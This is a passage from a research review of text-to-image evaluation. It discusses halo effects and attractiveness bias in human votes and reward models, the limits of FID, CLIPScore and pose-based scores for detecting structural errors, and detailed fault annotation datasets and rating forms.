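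A more important difference is that these raters, unlike people who vote in an app, had to answer a question about anatomy for every pair. After a few pairs, they would have known to look for deformed objects, and this could have affected their overall ratings too.

People can misjudge anatomy even when asked about it directly. In a separate test, Parthasarathy and colleagues rendered 3D human bodies, half of them with abnormal joint positions. A human evaluator classified 78.2% correctly, compared with 99% on a test of whether objects were positioned correctly relative to each other.

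### Liking an image can affect every other rating

The correlation between anatomy and overall ratings has two possible explanations. Raters may have noticed a malformed hand and liked the picture less because of it. Or they may have disliked the dull colours and marked down the anatomy too, without examining it. Psychologists call this a halo effect, where a general impression influences judgments of specific qualities. In the best-known example, people assume that attractive strangers are happier and more successful.

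Parthasarathy and colleagues found a weak association between anatomy and artifact scores. This is evidence against a very strong halo effect, in which a rater's general liking influences both scores, but it is compatible with a moderate one. Suppose general liking is the only thing that connects the two scores, and the overall rating measures that liking well. If each score correlates with the overall rating at 0.7, the two should correlate with each other at about 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If each correlates with it at 0.5, they should correlate with each other at only about 0.25.

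Object adherence is more informative because its scores were only weakly related to how much people liked the image. A halo that affected every answer would have raised these scores along with the rest. Raters can easily check whether a picture contains a dog, so they could answer without relying on their general impression. They may rely on it more for anatomy, where the answer is less obvious.

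Raters can also judge spelling separately from overall quality. *DCText* (2025) presents a method for drawing legible words in images and compares it with three others. Raters judged the method's text significantly more accurate than that of all three, but its overall image quality significantly better than that of only one. This is further evidence against a halo effect that influences every rating. It also suggests that correct lettering adds little to a rating of overall quality, at least when the instructions define quality as naturalness, aesthetic appeal and artistic style.

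Many studies cannot show what preference votes reward because they record only one overall vote. In *SCALE* (2026), 20 participants considered how well each image matched the prompt, how clear and detailed it was, and how realistic it looked, then chose the one they preferred overall. The instructions for realism covered both aesthetic appeal and freedom from artifacts. Votes on chatbot answers have a similar problem. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) finds that presentation is associated with winning, but that the effects of overlapping features are hard to separate.

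*CSFlow* (2026) separates structural correctness from preference in two stages. Participants first marked single images as correct or incorrect, checking for merged objects, wrong geometry and wrong text. An image could still pass with unnatural textures or shifted colours. Only pairs in which both images passed went on to a preference vote. The 393 preference votes should therefore depend less on structural errors, although the first stage may have missed some. This keeps attractive images with structural errors from winning, but it also means the votes don't show how many people would have chosen them.

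### Attractive faces win even when people judge quality

Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, tested for a halo effect. They asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces described as AI-generated, although two in each set were photographs of real people. Some participants ranked the images by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Participants then rated how attractive they found each face.

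The two photographs in a set should differ little in fidelity, since neither has any generation errors. Yet participants tended to rank the more attractive face higher, even when told to judge fidelity (p = 0.0018). The effect was larger when they were told to judge by aesthetic preference (p = 0.028 for the difference). So asking about fidelity reduces the influence of attractiveness but does not remove it. Participants who spent longer on the survey tended to show less bias, though this result was not statistically significant.

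However, photographs differ in lighting and focus, and good lighting may make a portrait look like a better picture and the person in it look more attractive. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the photographs, so they may have been generous to faces they had already placed high. The study would have been stronger if a separate group had rated the faces.

Mannering and colleagues also used the rankings to simulate a leaderboard. When they matched the more attractive AI faces against the less attractive real ones, the AI faces led by 124 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. When they matched the more attractive real faces against the less attractive AI ones, the real faces led by only 12 points. The two simulations aren't equivalent, because the gap in attractiveness was 34 points out of 100 in the first and 10 in the second, but they show that the choice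 of faces can decide which source of images appears better.

Reward models trained on votes give higher scores to attractive faces too. Mannering and colleagues edited 100 portraits to strengthen or weaken each of 40 attributes, such as youth, pale skin or attractiveness, then measured how the scores changed. Attractiveness correlated more strongly than any other attribute with scores from PickScore (0.64), HPS v2.1 (0.68) and HPSv3 (0.52). PickScore and HPS v2.1 start from CLIP, which has no preference training, and attractiveness was not among the top five attributes for CLIP. The bias therefore probably came from the votes.

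ImageReward had a weaker correlation with attractiveness, at 0.30. Its annotators answered detailed questions about fidelity before ranking the images, which may have reduced the halo effect. But ImageReward also uses a different underlying network and different images, so the annotation process may not explain the weaker correlation.

One of their examples closely resembles the guitar pair. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) to make an attractive face with visible artifacts, and GPT-Image-2 (2026) to make an unattractive face with a similar structure. All four reward models they tried scored the older model's image higher. PickScore gave it 20.52 and the newer model's image 20.03. This is a single pair chosen to illustrate the problem, but it shows that a pleasing face can outweigh visible faults in a score built from votes.

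People generally rate generated faces as more attractive than photographed ones. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) compares human ratings of faces from 23 generators with ratings of 614 photographs. Every generator's faces averaged at least 0.34 points higher than the photographs on a seven-point scale. Preference training could contribute to this, but so could training images with unusually many good-looking people.

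### Changing the look without changing the contents

Retouching provides a cleaner test of visual appeal, because it can change a photograph's light and colour while leaving the hands and objects as they were. *DEAR* (2025) reports votes between versions of the same photographs retouched by five experts, whose win rates ranged from 43.7% to 57.9%. DALL-E 3's advantage over Stable Diffusion 3 in Rapidata's preference votes corresponds to a win rate of 52.4%. The raters and images were different, but retouching alone seems able to change votes by more than the difference between these two generators.

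Experts who changed more settings tended to win more often, with a correlation of 0.65. With only five experts, this is weak evidence that people like heavier editing, and the expert who changed the fewest settings still won 52.1% of the time. Each expert changed about 8 to 12 settings per photograph on average, so these results don't show whether voters were responding to colour, contrast or something else.

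*MR-IQA-2* (2026) compares average human quality scores in six datasets with measurements of sharpness, brightness, contrast, saturation and colourfulness. Scores generally rose with sharpness, while the other features had weaker or less consistent relationships with them. This is some evidence that people reward sharp images, but weaker evidence that they reward saturated colours. However, the finding is a correlation in ratings of single images, and sharper images may also be better in other ways.

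Resolution can also affect votes, and researchers have handled it in different ways. Ma and colleagues told raters to disregard image size, which works only if people can tell when size is influencing them. *ReNO* (2024) describes a safer method, in which the researchers shrank a larger model's images to 512 by 512 pixels before showing them beside images of that size. ReNO adjusts a generator's random starting noise so that the finished image gets a higher score from reward models. Raters judged aesthetics and faithfulness to the prompt separately, and they favoured the adjusted images by a wider margin on aesthetics than on faithfulness.

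None of these experiments varied appearance and structure independently. A researcher could do this by making four versions of the guitar picture, with taut or slack strings and with or without retouching, and collecting votes on every pair. *DEAR* gives a rough idea of how heavily voters would have to penalize slack strings to cancel out the benefit of retouching. Its most successful expert won 57.9% of votes, equivalent to a lead of 0.32 in the Bradley–Terry formula used for reward models. If the playable guitar won less than 57.9% of votes against the broken one when both had the same finish, retouching of similar strength would be enough for the broken guitar to beat an unretouched playable one.

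## Can FID and CLIPScore detect broken structure?

Votes take money and time to collect, so researchers also use automatic scores. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. CLIPScore measures how well a single image matches a caption. Both are older than today's text-to-image models, and neither was designed to find structural errors such as slack guitar strings.

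### How FID works

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced FID to measure how closely the output of a GAN matches real data. The calculation has four steps:

1. Run the real images through Inception-v3, a network trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of a labelled collection called ImageNet. Ignore the category it chooses and record the 2,048 numbers it computes just before choosing. These are the image's features.
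2. Do the same for the generated images, usually 50,000 of them.
3. For each set, calculate the mean of every feature (μ) and the covariance matrix (Σ), which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. This treats each set as a Gaussian, a bell curve in 2,048 dimensions.
4. Calculate the distance between the two Gaussians:

FID = ||μ1 − μ2||² + Tr(Σ1 + Σ2 − 2(Σ1Σ2)^½)

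Tr is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. A lower FID is better, and it is 0 only when the two sets have the same means and covariances.

Suppose FID used a single feature, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the real images, and a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 across the generated ones. The first part of the formula is the squared difference between the means, (0 − 1)² = 1. The variances are 1 and 4, so the second part is 1 + 4 − 2√(1 × 4) = 1. The FID is the sum of the two parts, 2.

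Suppose that one feature had a value of 1 for every image with a malformed hand and 0 for every other image, and that it was uncorrelated with all the other features. If 5,000 of the 50,000 generated images had a malformed hand and no real image did, this feature would add 0.01 to FID for the difference in means and 0.09 for the difference in spread, or 0.1 in total. The total would be the same whichever 5,000 images had the malformed hands. A developer could tell from FID that something was wrong with the set, but could not use it to decide which guitar picture to throw away. FID also doesn't provide the score for each picture that the reinforcement learning described earlier needs.

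This example also favors FID, because it assumes a feature that responds strongly to hands. If a malformed hand changed the feature by 0.1 instead of 1, the contribution would drop from 0.1 to 0.001.

### Why Inception features may barely register a bad hand

A network that sorts pictures into categories only needs features that help it tell the categories apart. ImageNet has a category for acoustic guitars, but the network can recognise a guitar without checking that the strings are taut. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) add in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* that such networks rely more on texture than on shape, whereas most structural errors are errors of shape. Each of the 2,048 features is also averaged over an 8-by-8 grid of positions, so it doesn't record where in the picture anything appeared.

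To see which parts of an image affect FID, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues calculated the statistics for 49,999 generated images, added one more and traced which of its regions most influenced the result. For portraits, these regions were mostly outside the face. ImageNet has no category for people or faces, so the network responded to things like seat belts, bow ties and academic caps. The network did better on cats, which have several ImageNet categories.

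Kynkäänniemi and colleagues then tested whether FID could improve without better pictures. They generated 250,000 images, weighted them to minimise FID, and drew 50,000 at random, with high-weight images more likely to be picked. The generator stayed the same. FID fell from 5.30 to 1.78 on portraits, and by 42–72% across five datasets. They write that a 60% improvement should be completely obvious to the eye, but they could find no clear improvement. Among the portraits, clear visual artifacts were about equally common in the images with the highest and lowest weights, so the lower FID didn't come from throwing out broken images.

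A similar effect can arise in ordinary development, without anyone deliberately selecting images. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared two face generators, StyleGAN2 and Projected FastGAN, at a point where they had about the same FID and similar variety. Projected FastGAN produced many more distorted faces. During training, it had received feedback from a network trained on ImageNet, which probably taught it to reproduce the features FID measures. This is the most direct evidence that two generators can have the same FID and very different rates of structural error.

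However, when Heusel and colleagues damaged photographs of faces in several ways, FID rose steadily as the damage increased. One kind of damage was a swirl, which twists part of the picture without changing its colours. So FID can register bent shapes, at least when the distortion is large and affects every image in the set, which is a much bigger change than a sixth finger in some of the images.

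### How well FID agrees with people

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) ran the largest test of FID against human judgment in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*. They generated images with 41 models trained on four datasets: CIFAR-10 (small pictures of objects and animals), ImageNet, faces and bedrooms. More than 1,000 paid participants judged one image at a time as real or generated, giving 207,000 responses. A model's score was the share of its images that people mistook for real. The design follows HYPE, an earlier test whose scores showed no correlation with FID.

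Outside CIFAR-10, Stein and colleagues found no strong correlation between people's errors and any common measure based on Inception features. Diffusion models fooled people most often on every dataset except faces, where they were level with GANs, yet GANs often had the better FID. Differences in variety did not explain this mismatch. A lack of variety can worsen a generator's FID, and people judging single images wouldn't notice it, but one GAN was further from the real images in variety than most diffusion models and still had a better FID.

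*Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2024) tested whether FID detects a deliberate drop in image quality. The test used Muse, a text-to-image model that refines a picture over many steps, and compared the full version with one that stopped early. For each of 1,633 prompts, three raters saw an image from each version and chose the one that looked better.

| | Full model | Stopped early |
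|---|---|---|
| Share of comparisons won | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| FID (lower is better) | 21.40 | 18.42 |

FID gave a better score to the version that raters almost always rejected. This comparison covers only one pair of models, and the early-stopped images may have looked unfinished rather than structurally wrong.

A second experiment comes closer to testing structural damage. Jayasumana and colleagues converted Muse images into grids of codes, randomly replaced each code with 20% probability, and turned the grids back into images. The results were visibly distorted, but FID improved from 21.40 to 18.02. Replacing codes can change what a patch of the image shows, as generation errors do, whereas blur and random noise, which FID handles well, degrade an image without changing what it depicts.

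### Do newer distribution metrics fix this?

Researchers can change either the features FID uses or its distance formula. Stein and colleagues mainly recommend changing the features. When they kept the formula but took the features from DINOv2, a network trained without category labels on a large, varied set of images, the distance agreed much better with human judgments. Their heatmaps suggest that DINOv2 usually responds to the structure of the whole image, while Inception responds to whichever object it recognises.

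The FID formula is also flawed because it uses only means and covariances. For example, if a feature has a value of −1 for half the images in a set and +1 for the other half, its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. The formula gives a distance of 0 between this set and a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation, even though the two have different shapes. *What FID Hides* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which researchers started from random noise and adjusted 512 small images until their feature statistics matched those of real photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, better than the 58.6 for a fresh set of real photographs. A generator is unlikely to produce such images by chance. But the score of 58.6 also shows that FID is unreliable on small samples, because it came from comparing real photographs with other real photographs. Jayasumana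 and colleagues needed more than 20,000 images for a stable estimate.

Kernel Inception Distance (KID) replaces FID's formula but keeps the Inception features, and it shares many of FID's problems. It also gave a better score to the early-stopped Muse model, and Kynkäänniemi and colleagues' reweighting distorted its scores just as much.

Jayasumana and colleagues change both parts in a measure called CMMD. It takes its features from CLIP, the network behind PickScore, and compares the two sets image by image:

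CMMD = 1,000 × (average k within the real set + average k within the generated set − 2 × average k between the sets)

Here k measures how similar two images are. It equals 1 when their features are identical and falls towards 0 as the features move apart. If the two sets are alike, an image resembles members of the other set as much as members of its own, and the terms cancel out. CMMD does not assume that the features follow a bell curve. It gave the full Muse model a better (lower) score, 0.721 against 0.951, and it correctly rose to 1.190 when the researchers scrambled the codes.

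CLIP features also separated the two face generators with equal FIDs. When Kynkäänniemi and colleagues recalculated the distance with these features, StyleGAN2 scored significantly better than Projected FastGAN, which had produced more distorted faces. A distribution metric can therefore reflect structural errors if they are common and prominent enough and its features are sensitive to them.

Smaller errors are a harder test. Participants in Stein and colleagues' experiment judged overall realism, which depends on skin texture and lighting as well as anatomy, so agreement with them doesn't show that DINOv2 features capture errors such as a malformed hand. Stein and colleagues also found that CLIP concentrates on a few main objects, and suggest this is because captions rarely describe fine details. *M3-Score* (2026) argues that CLIP features also lack the specialised knowledge needed to judge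 anatomy in medical images.

### CLIPScore measures the match with the caption

CLIPScore does give each image its own score. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, designed it to judge captions written by a computer for existing photographs. People who evaluate image generators use it the other way round, with a fixed prompt and a new picture. The score depends on the angle between CLIP's vectors for the image and the caption:

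CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cosine similarity, 0)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Hessel and colleagues saw values between about 0 and 0.4, so they multiplied by 2.5 to spread the scores from 0 to 1. A similarity of 0.30 becomes a score of 0.75.

CLIPScore measures how well a picture matches its prompt. Both guitar pictures match, so even a perfect measure of this would not rank the playable guitar higher.

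CLIP might also fail to detect the fault. The version that Hessel and colleagues used works at the same low resolution as HPS v2 and divides each image into a 7-by-7 grid of patches, each 32 pixels wide. A hand eleven pixels wide would span about a third of a patch. The network then summarises all 49 patches in 512 numbers.

A single vector for the whole caption may also lose information about counts, relations and word order. CLIP learns to match each image with its own caption rather than the captions of other images. Most of those other captions describe something unrelated, so recognising the main objects is usually enough. A photograph of a dog chasing a cat will rarely be compared with the caption "a cat chasing a dog", or one of three apples with "four apples". CLIP's text network receives the words in order and could learn such distinctions, but its training rarely requires them.

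Hessel and colleagues' results fit this explanation, though they don't test it directly. In one experiment, they compared a correct caption with a copy in which one noun was wrong, such as "bicycle" instead of "motorcycle". CLIPScore scored the correct caption higher 87.2% of the time (chance is 50%). In another, they measured how often CLIPScore agreed with the majority of human raters about which of two captions was better. It agreed 99.3% of the time when one caption was wrong, but only 56.5% when both were correct and written by people. That last comparison was hard for every measure tested, and the best reached 65.4%. These tests show that CLIPScore is good at detecting a wrong object, but they give no reason to trust it on finer distinctions.

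### Scores based on body joints

Another approach uses a pose estimator, a network already trained to find body joints such as elbows and wrists in a picture and give a confidence score for each. The scores might be lower for the joints of a malformed or missing limb, so a low score could be a sign of bad anatomy.

In *We Still See Broken Limbs*, Käs, Schönherr and Leibe (2026) argue that FID, KID and CLIPScore are unsuitable for assessing anatomy, but they did not test this claim. They asked ten annotators to compare 10,002 pairs of generated images of people and pick the image with the more correct anatomy, based on the number of limbs, their proportions and how the joints fitted together. They told the annotators to ignore beauty and the match with the prompt. The annotators had no preference in 33% of cases.

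The supplement to *We Still See Broken Limbs* compares these choices with the confidence of five pose estimators. Käs and colleagues combined each estimator's confidences in three ways (lowest, average or highest) and tried five thresholds for ignoring uncertain joints. The best of the 75 combinations agreed with the annotators 59.0% of the time, and the worst 49.9%. The 59.0% is probably slightly inflated because it is the highest of 75 results.

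The annotators judged only anatomy, so a preference for prettier pictures is unlikely to explain the low agreement. A more likely explanation is that the pose estimator's confidence measures how easy a joint is to find. A hand with six fingers may still score well because its wrist is clear, while a correctly drawn yogi may get a low score because one arm is hidden behind her back. The slack guitar strings would not affect the score, since a pose estimator detects only bodies.

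Käs and colleagues got much better results when they trained a network on the anatomy votes. Across several ways of generating images, the network's average score had a correlation of 0.94 with how often people preferred the images to those of a baseline model. This correlation is between averages, so it is weaker evidence about individual pictures, and some of the methods had used the same score to select or train their outputs. Still, the result suggests that a learned score can track anatomy when it is trained on votes about anatomy.

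Another option is to ask a model directly about each image. *Towards Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences* (2026) prompts the model to briefly describe the face, hands and limbs, then answer yes or no to whether there is a distortion. Its list of faults includes joints that bend the wrong way, extra limbs, and limbs that merge into clothing or furniture.

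### What researchers still use FID for

These criticisms are several years old, but FID remains common. *Making Reconstruction FID Predictive of Diffusion Generation FID* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) treats it as the measure of image quality that a test that needs less compute should predict. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses FID and KID to decide whether combining several diffusion models produces better images. *M3-Score* describes FID as the most frequently reported metric for synthetic medical images, and *Automated Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation for Underwater Litter Detection* (2026) uses FID and KID to check whether artificial underwater scenes look real.

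FID has a smaller role in other papers. *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* (2025) reports it alongside CMMD, CLIPScore and ImageReward, and *A Model-Internal Protocol for Assessing Multimodal Models as Integrated Systems* (2026) lists FID and CLIPScore only as auxiliary metrics.

FID is still worth keeping for good reasons. Heusel and colleagues wanted to know whether a generator's output as a whole resembles real data, which is a different task from finding faults in single images. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues criticize FID but consider it highly dependable for following a training run, and say that large values reliably indicate a failed one. When small changes in settings improve FID, the pictures generally get better too. FID is less dependable for comparing generators with different designs or training methods.

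FID also measures variety, which ratings of single images ignore. A generator that draws the same flawless guitarist every time someone asks for one could keep winning votes. In the one-feature example, if the real images have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and every generated image sits at 0, the FID is (1 − 0)² = 1 even though the means match. Stein and colleagues found a real case in the diffusion model DiT, where a setting that pushes images towards typical examples of each category made them more convincing to people but less varied. The DINOv2 version of the distance ranked the more varied output higher, although it still gave the less varied output a very good score.

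The drawback is that FID combines realism and variety in one number. *What FID Hides* describes image sets made with this kind of setting at different strengths. The images were unrealistic when the setting was too weak and too similar to one another when it was too strong. FID doesn't show which of these failures occurred, so a developer whose FID gets worse still has to look at the images to find out why.

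## What does detailed human inspection record that a vote does not?

A rater who inspects the glossy guitar picture can mark the slack strings and the six-fingered hand, and score the picture low for plausibility and high for looks. A developer can then see what is wrong with the picture and where, whereas a vote would show only that it won.

Researchers rarely collected this much detail in the early years of text-to-image generation. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 37 papers, most of them published between 2017 and 2022, and found that 17 relied entirely on automatic measures. Of the 20 that included human evaluation, ten had people choose the best image from two or more, nine had them rank several images and three used a numeric scale (some used more than one method). Only four of the 20 reported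 how many people rated each image, and none reported how far the raters agreed, so readers could not judge whether different raters would have given the same result.

### Marking faults on the image

Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, asked for far more detail. Their dataset, RichHF-18K, covers about 18,000 images from Pick-a-Pic. Three annotators work through each image in the same order:

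1. Examine the image and read its prompt.
2. Click on every spot that looks implausible and every spot that doesn't match the prompt. Each click covers a disc with a radius of one-twentieth of the image's height.
3. Click on the words in the prompt that the image leaves out or gets wrong.
4. Score the image from 1 to 5 for plausibility, match with the prompt, aesthetics and overall quality.

The researchers average the scores and take a majority vote on each word. They also average the discs into a heatmap, which is highest where all three annotators clicked.

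With these scores, the glossy guitarist could get a 2 for plausibility and a 5 for aesthetics. But the instructions for plausibility count excessive blur as a fault, as well as distorted bodies, objects and text, so a soft-focus picture of a playable guitar could lose points too.

At least one of the three annotators marked a fault on the implausibility map for all but 69 of the 995 test images. A single click by one person is enough to make a map non-empty, so many of these faults may be minor.

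*Detecting Human Artifacts from Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Zhang and Zhang, 2024) covers only human bodies. Its Human Artifact Dataset has 37,554 images from SDXL, DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3 and Midjourney. Annotators draw a box around any badly drawn face, torso, arm, hand, leg or foot. A missing part can't be boxed, so for missing and extra parts they box the whole person and pick from 12 classes, such as "missing arm" or "extra leg". About 9,600 of the 84,852 labels mark missing or extra parts.

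The GenBlemish-27K dataset, from *Agentic Retoucher for Text-To-Image Generation* (Shen, Liang and colleagues, 2026), marks faults in objects and lettering as well as bodies. It has 27,507 marked regions in 6,025 images from more than 20 generators, an average of 4.6 per image. Several annotators independently mark the centre of each fault, choose one of 12 categories and write a short description, which a vision-language model then expands. The categories include deformed objects and faulty interactions between people and objects, so they would cover the slack strings.

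Experts agreed with the annotators' majority vote more than 95% of the time. That suggests most of the marks are right, but it doesn't show how many faults none of the annotators caught.

Hands account for 46.8% of the marks in GenBlemish-27K and faces for another 15.7%. Generators draw hands badly, but annotators also pay special attention to them. Liang and colleagues noticed their annotators marking more faults on hands and faces than necessary and kept asking them to be less nitpicky. Annotators also missed faults in less prominent parts of the picture. When Wang and colleagues trained a detector on annotators' labels and checked its most confident apparent mistakes, some were real faults, including a distorted face and extra arms.

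A dataset with over 60% of its marks on hands and faces may well undercount faults in objects. Inspection may therefore have a milder form of the bias towards anatomy found in visitors' comments in the Northwestern experiment.

### Scores trained on votes hardly track the marked faults

Because annotators inspected images from Pick-a-Pic, their scores can be compared with PickScore, which Kirstain and colleagues trained on Pick-a-Pic votes. Liang and colleagues calculated the correlation between PickScore and each of the four human scores on the test images.

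| Human score | Correlation with PickScore |
|---|---|
| Match with the prompt | 0.35 |
| Overall quality | 0.20 |
| Aesthetics | 0.13 |
| Plausibility | 0.01 |

On this test, PickScore is most strongly linked to how well an image matches its prompt. It gives almost no information about whether the image is plausible. It isn't a good measure of beauty either, so the result doesn't show that votes reward looks at the expense of structure.

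CLIP, the network PickScore is built on, can pick up some information about the faults when its training labels contain it. When Liang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on the plausibility scores, its predictions correlated with those scores at 0.39. A larger model that they designed for the task reached 0.69.

The comparison is still somewhat unfair to PickScore, which was trained to compare images made from the same prompt. The test set has images from many prompts, and the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't ensure that scores are comparable between them. This could lower all four correlations, though it doesn't obviously explain why the correlation is so much lower for plausibility than for prompt match.

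Wang and colleagues ran a similar test with HPS v2 and ImageReward on 4,180 images, of which 2,917 had at least one labelled body fault. They measured how often each model scored a clean image above a faulty one (the AUC), where guessing gives 50%. Both models came out below 50%, so the faulty images tended to score higher. Again, the images came from different prompts. A picture of several people dancing gives a generator more chances to draw a bad hand than a simple portrait does, and it may also be more interesting.

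### How much do hands count in a vote?

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *VisionReward*, tried to work out how much each detail contributes to people's preferences. Annotators graded 48,000 images on aspects such as symmetry, clarity and the drawing of hands. They could grade hands as perfect or as having minor, obvious or serious errors. The researchers then converted each scale into yes/no questions. For example, choosing "minor errors" counted as answering yes to "Do the human hands avoid obvious errors?" The annotators' yes/no answers were consistent 89% of the time.

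Xu and colleagues trained a vision-language model to answer these questions about new images. An image's score is the sum of the weights of the questions that get a "yes":

R = Σ wᵢ · 1[Aᵢ = "yes"]

Aᵢ is the answer to question i, and wᵢ is the weight of that question. The term 1[Aᵢ = "yes"] equals 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. An image that gets a yes on three questions, with weights of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, scores 0.35.

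To choose the weights, the researchers used 44,000 pairs of images with known human preferences from the HPS v2 and ImageReward datasets. They ran a logistic regression on the differences between the two sets of answers for each pair. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with R as the score, so each weight can be converted into a predicted share of votes.

The table adds up the weights for several groups of questions. The last column gives the predicted win rate for an image that passes every question in a group against one that fails them all, if their other answers are the same.

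| Questions about | Total weight | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the prompt | 2.354 | 91% |
| Richness (full or varied content) | 0.894 | 71% |
| Clarity | 0.216 | 55% |
| Symmetry | 0.171 | 54% |
| Body | 0.167 | 54% |
| Face | 0.108 | 53% |
| Hands | 0.072 | 52% |
| Realism of details | 0 | 50% |
| Quality of lighting | 0 | 50% |

By this formula, an image with perfect hands would win only 52 votes out of 100 against an otherwise identical image with serious errors in the hands. Clarity has three times the weight of hands, and richness has twelve times. Most of the weight on richness comes from a single question about whether the image is empty, which nearly any picture should pass. Without that question, richness has a weight of 0.311, still about four times that of hands. Prompt match also matters less in practice than its weight suggests, because two images made from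 the same prompt seldom differ by the full range of prompt-match scores.

However, the weights don't show that votes mainly reward visual polish. The weights for bodies, faces and hands add up to 0.347, not far below the 0.411 for clarity, brightness and colour combined. Beautiful lighting and beautiful faces get no weight. The result for faces is surprising, because Mannering and colleagues found that reward models give attractive faces higher scores.

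None of the image questions is about whether an object could work. The closest ones are about whether the details are realistic, and all of those have a weight of zero, so a flaw such as slack guitar strings would have little effect on the score.

The low weight on hands is weak evidence that voters don't care about them, because the regression used the model's answers instead of the annotators'. On a test set, the model was right only 26% of the time about whether hands were essentially correct and 38% of the time about whether they avoided obvious errors, both below the 50% expected from random guessing. Answers this inaccurate can't predict votes, even if people strongly dislike bad hands. The model was right 90% of the time about whether hands were perfect, but that question may be easy if perfect hands are rare.

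The fitting method also makes individual weights hard to interpret. When several questions overlap, regression may put most of the weight on one of them, and the researchers set any negative weight to zero. For example, images that avoid very coarse details tend to win votes (a correlation of 0.247, among the higher ones in the list), yet the question about coarse details has no weight. The hand questions also correlate weakly with preference, between −0.015 and 0.066, but these correlations depend on the same unreliable answers.

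The formula predicts votes about as well as a conventional reward model. It matched people's choices in 81.7% of the test image pairs from HPS v2's dataset, compared with 83.3% for HPS v2. The formula's main benefit is that a developer can see which answers produced a score.

Separate scores also let a developer avoid training on a pretty picture with broken structure. Xu and colleagues keep a pair for training only if the winner does at least as well as the loser on every dimension, such as composition, image quality and fidelity (which covers details, faces, bodies and hands). They would drop the pair if the glossy guitarist beat the plain one but had a lower fidelity score.

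One experiment used DPO to train SDXL, an open image generator, on three sets of roughly 770,000 pairs each. The first set came from people's votes in Pick-a-Pic, the second from HPS v2's scores, and the third from VisionReward's scores with the extra rule.

| Training pairs | Image quality | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| None (original SDXL) | 0.550 | 0.009 |
| Pick-a-Pic votes | 0.588 | 0.009 |
| HPS v2 | 0.630 | 0.010 |
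| VisionReward | 0.670 | 0.017 |

Training on votes raised the image quality score and left the fidelity score unchanged. VisionReward produced all of these scores, which accounts for part of the lead of the generator trained with it. The comparison between the original generator and the one trained on votes doesn't have that problem, but it still depends on VisionReward, which judges hands badly.

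### Using the marks to train and repair

Developers can use marks and separate scores in ways they can't use votes, but they need a trained predictor to produce those marks and scores for new images.

Liang and colleagues trained such a predictor on RichHF-18K and used it to improve Muse, a generator whose images were not in the dataset. They had Muse make eight images for each of 12,564 prompts, kept the best of the eight if its predicted plausibility score was above a fixed threshold, and fine-tuned Muse on the kept images. Six people then compared the original and fine-tuned versions on 100 new prompts, judging only plausibility. They preferred the fine-tuned version in 51.8% of comparisons and the original in 16.8%, and saw little difference in the rest.

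Fine-tuning clearly improved plausibility, the quality that Liang and colleagues selected for. But they didn't compare the result with Muse fine-tuned on images chosen by PickScore or at random, so any sensible filter might have produced some of the gain. The judges also didn't say which images looked better, so we can't tell whether the more plausible images were less appealing.

Wang and colleagues got a smaller gain from labels for specific faults. They ran their detector on images from SDXL and added phrases such as "weird hand" to the prompts of images with the matching fault. Fine-tuning on these images and prompts taught SDXL to associate the phrases with the faults, and the researchers then instructed it to avoid the phrases when generating images. Fifteen people compared 200 pairs of images and picked the one with fewer or milder body faults. They chose the fine-tuned version 55.0%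 of the time and the original 38.7%. The original received the same instruction, so the difference comes from the fine-tuning.

Heatmaps can also be used to repair a picture instead of replacing it. Liang and colleagues turn the predicted heatmap into a mask covering the faulty region, have Muse redraw that region several times, and keep the version with the highest predicted plausibility. They show convincing examples, including a house and a decorated baseball, but give no success rate.

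Shen and colleagues measured the effect of repairs. Their system finds each fault, describes it and passes the description to an editing tool, repeating until it finds nothing more to fix. With an editor called Qwen-Edit, it raised the average plausibility score on GenBlemish-27K from 44.21 to 47.10. The same editor reached only 44.44 without the detected faults to guide it, so most of the improvement came from knowing what to fix and where, which a vote can't supply. The scores came from RichHF-style automatic metrics, but five human participants also rated 83.2% of the repaired images as better than the originals and 6.6% as worse.

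### Does the form of the question change the result?

Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, collected about 108,000 ratings to test whether the rating form affects the conclusions. They compared four generators (Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL, Muse and a version of Imagen) on two sets of about 1,000 prompts, one drawn from existing datasets and the other covering specific skills such as counting. All the ratings measured faithfulness to the prompt, so the results don't directly apply to structural errors.

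Raters gave an image a single score, marked each word of the prompt as matched or not, answered questions about parts of the prompt, or chose between two images side by side. The table shows average agreement among raters, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Form | Existing prompts | Skill-based prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Word by word | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Questions | 0.66 | 0.73 |
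| Single score | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Side by side | 0.45 | 0.49 |

Raters agreed most when they checked the prompt piece by piece and least when they chose between two images. Part of this gap may come from the rating forms themselves. Many words in a prompt are easy to check, which raises agreement, while raters have little basis for choosing between two images that match the prompt equally well.

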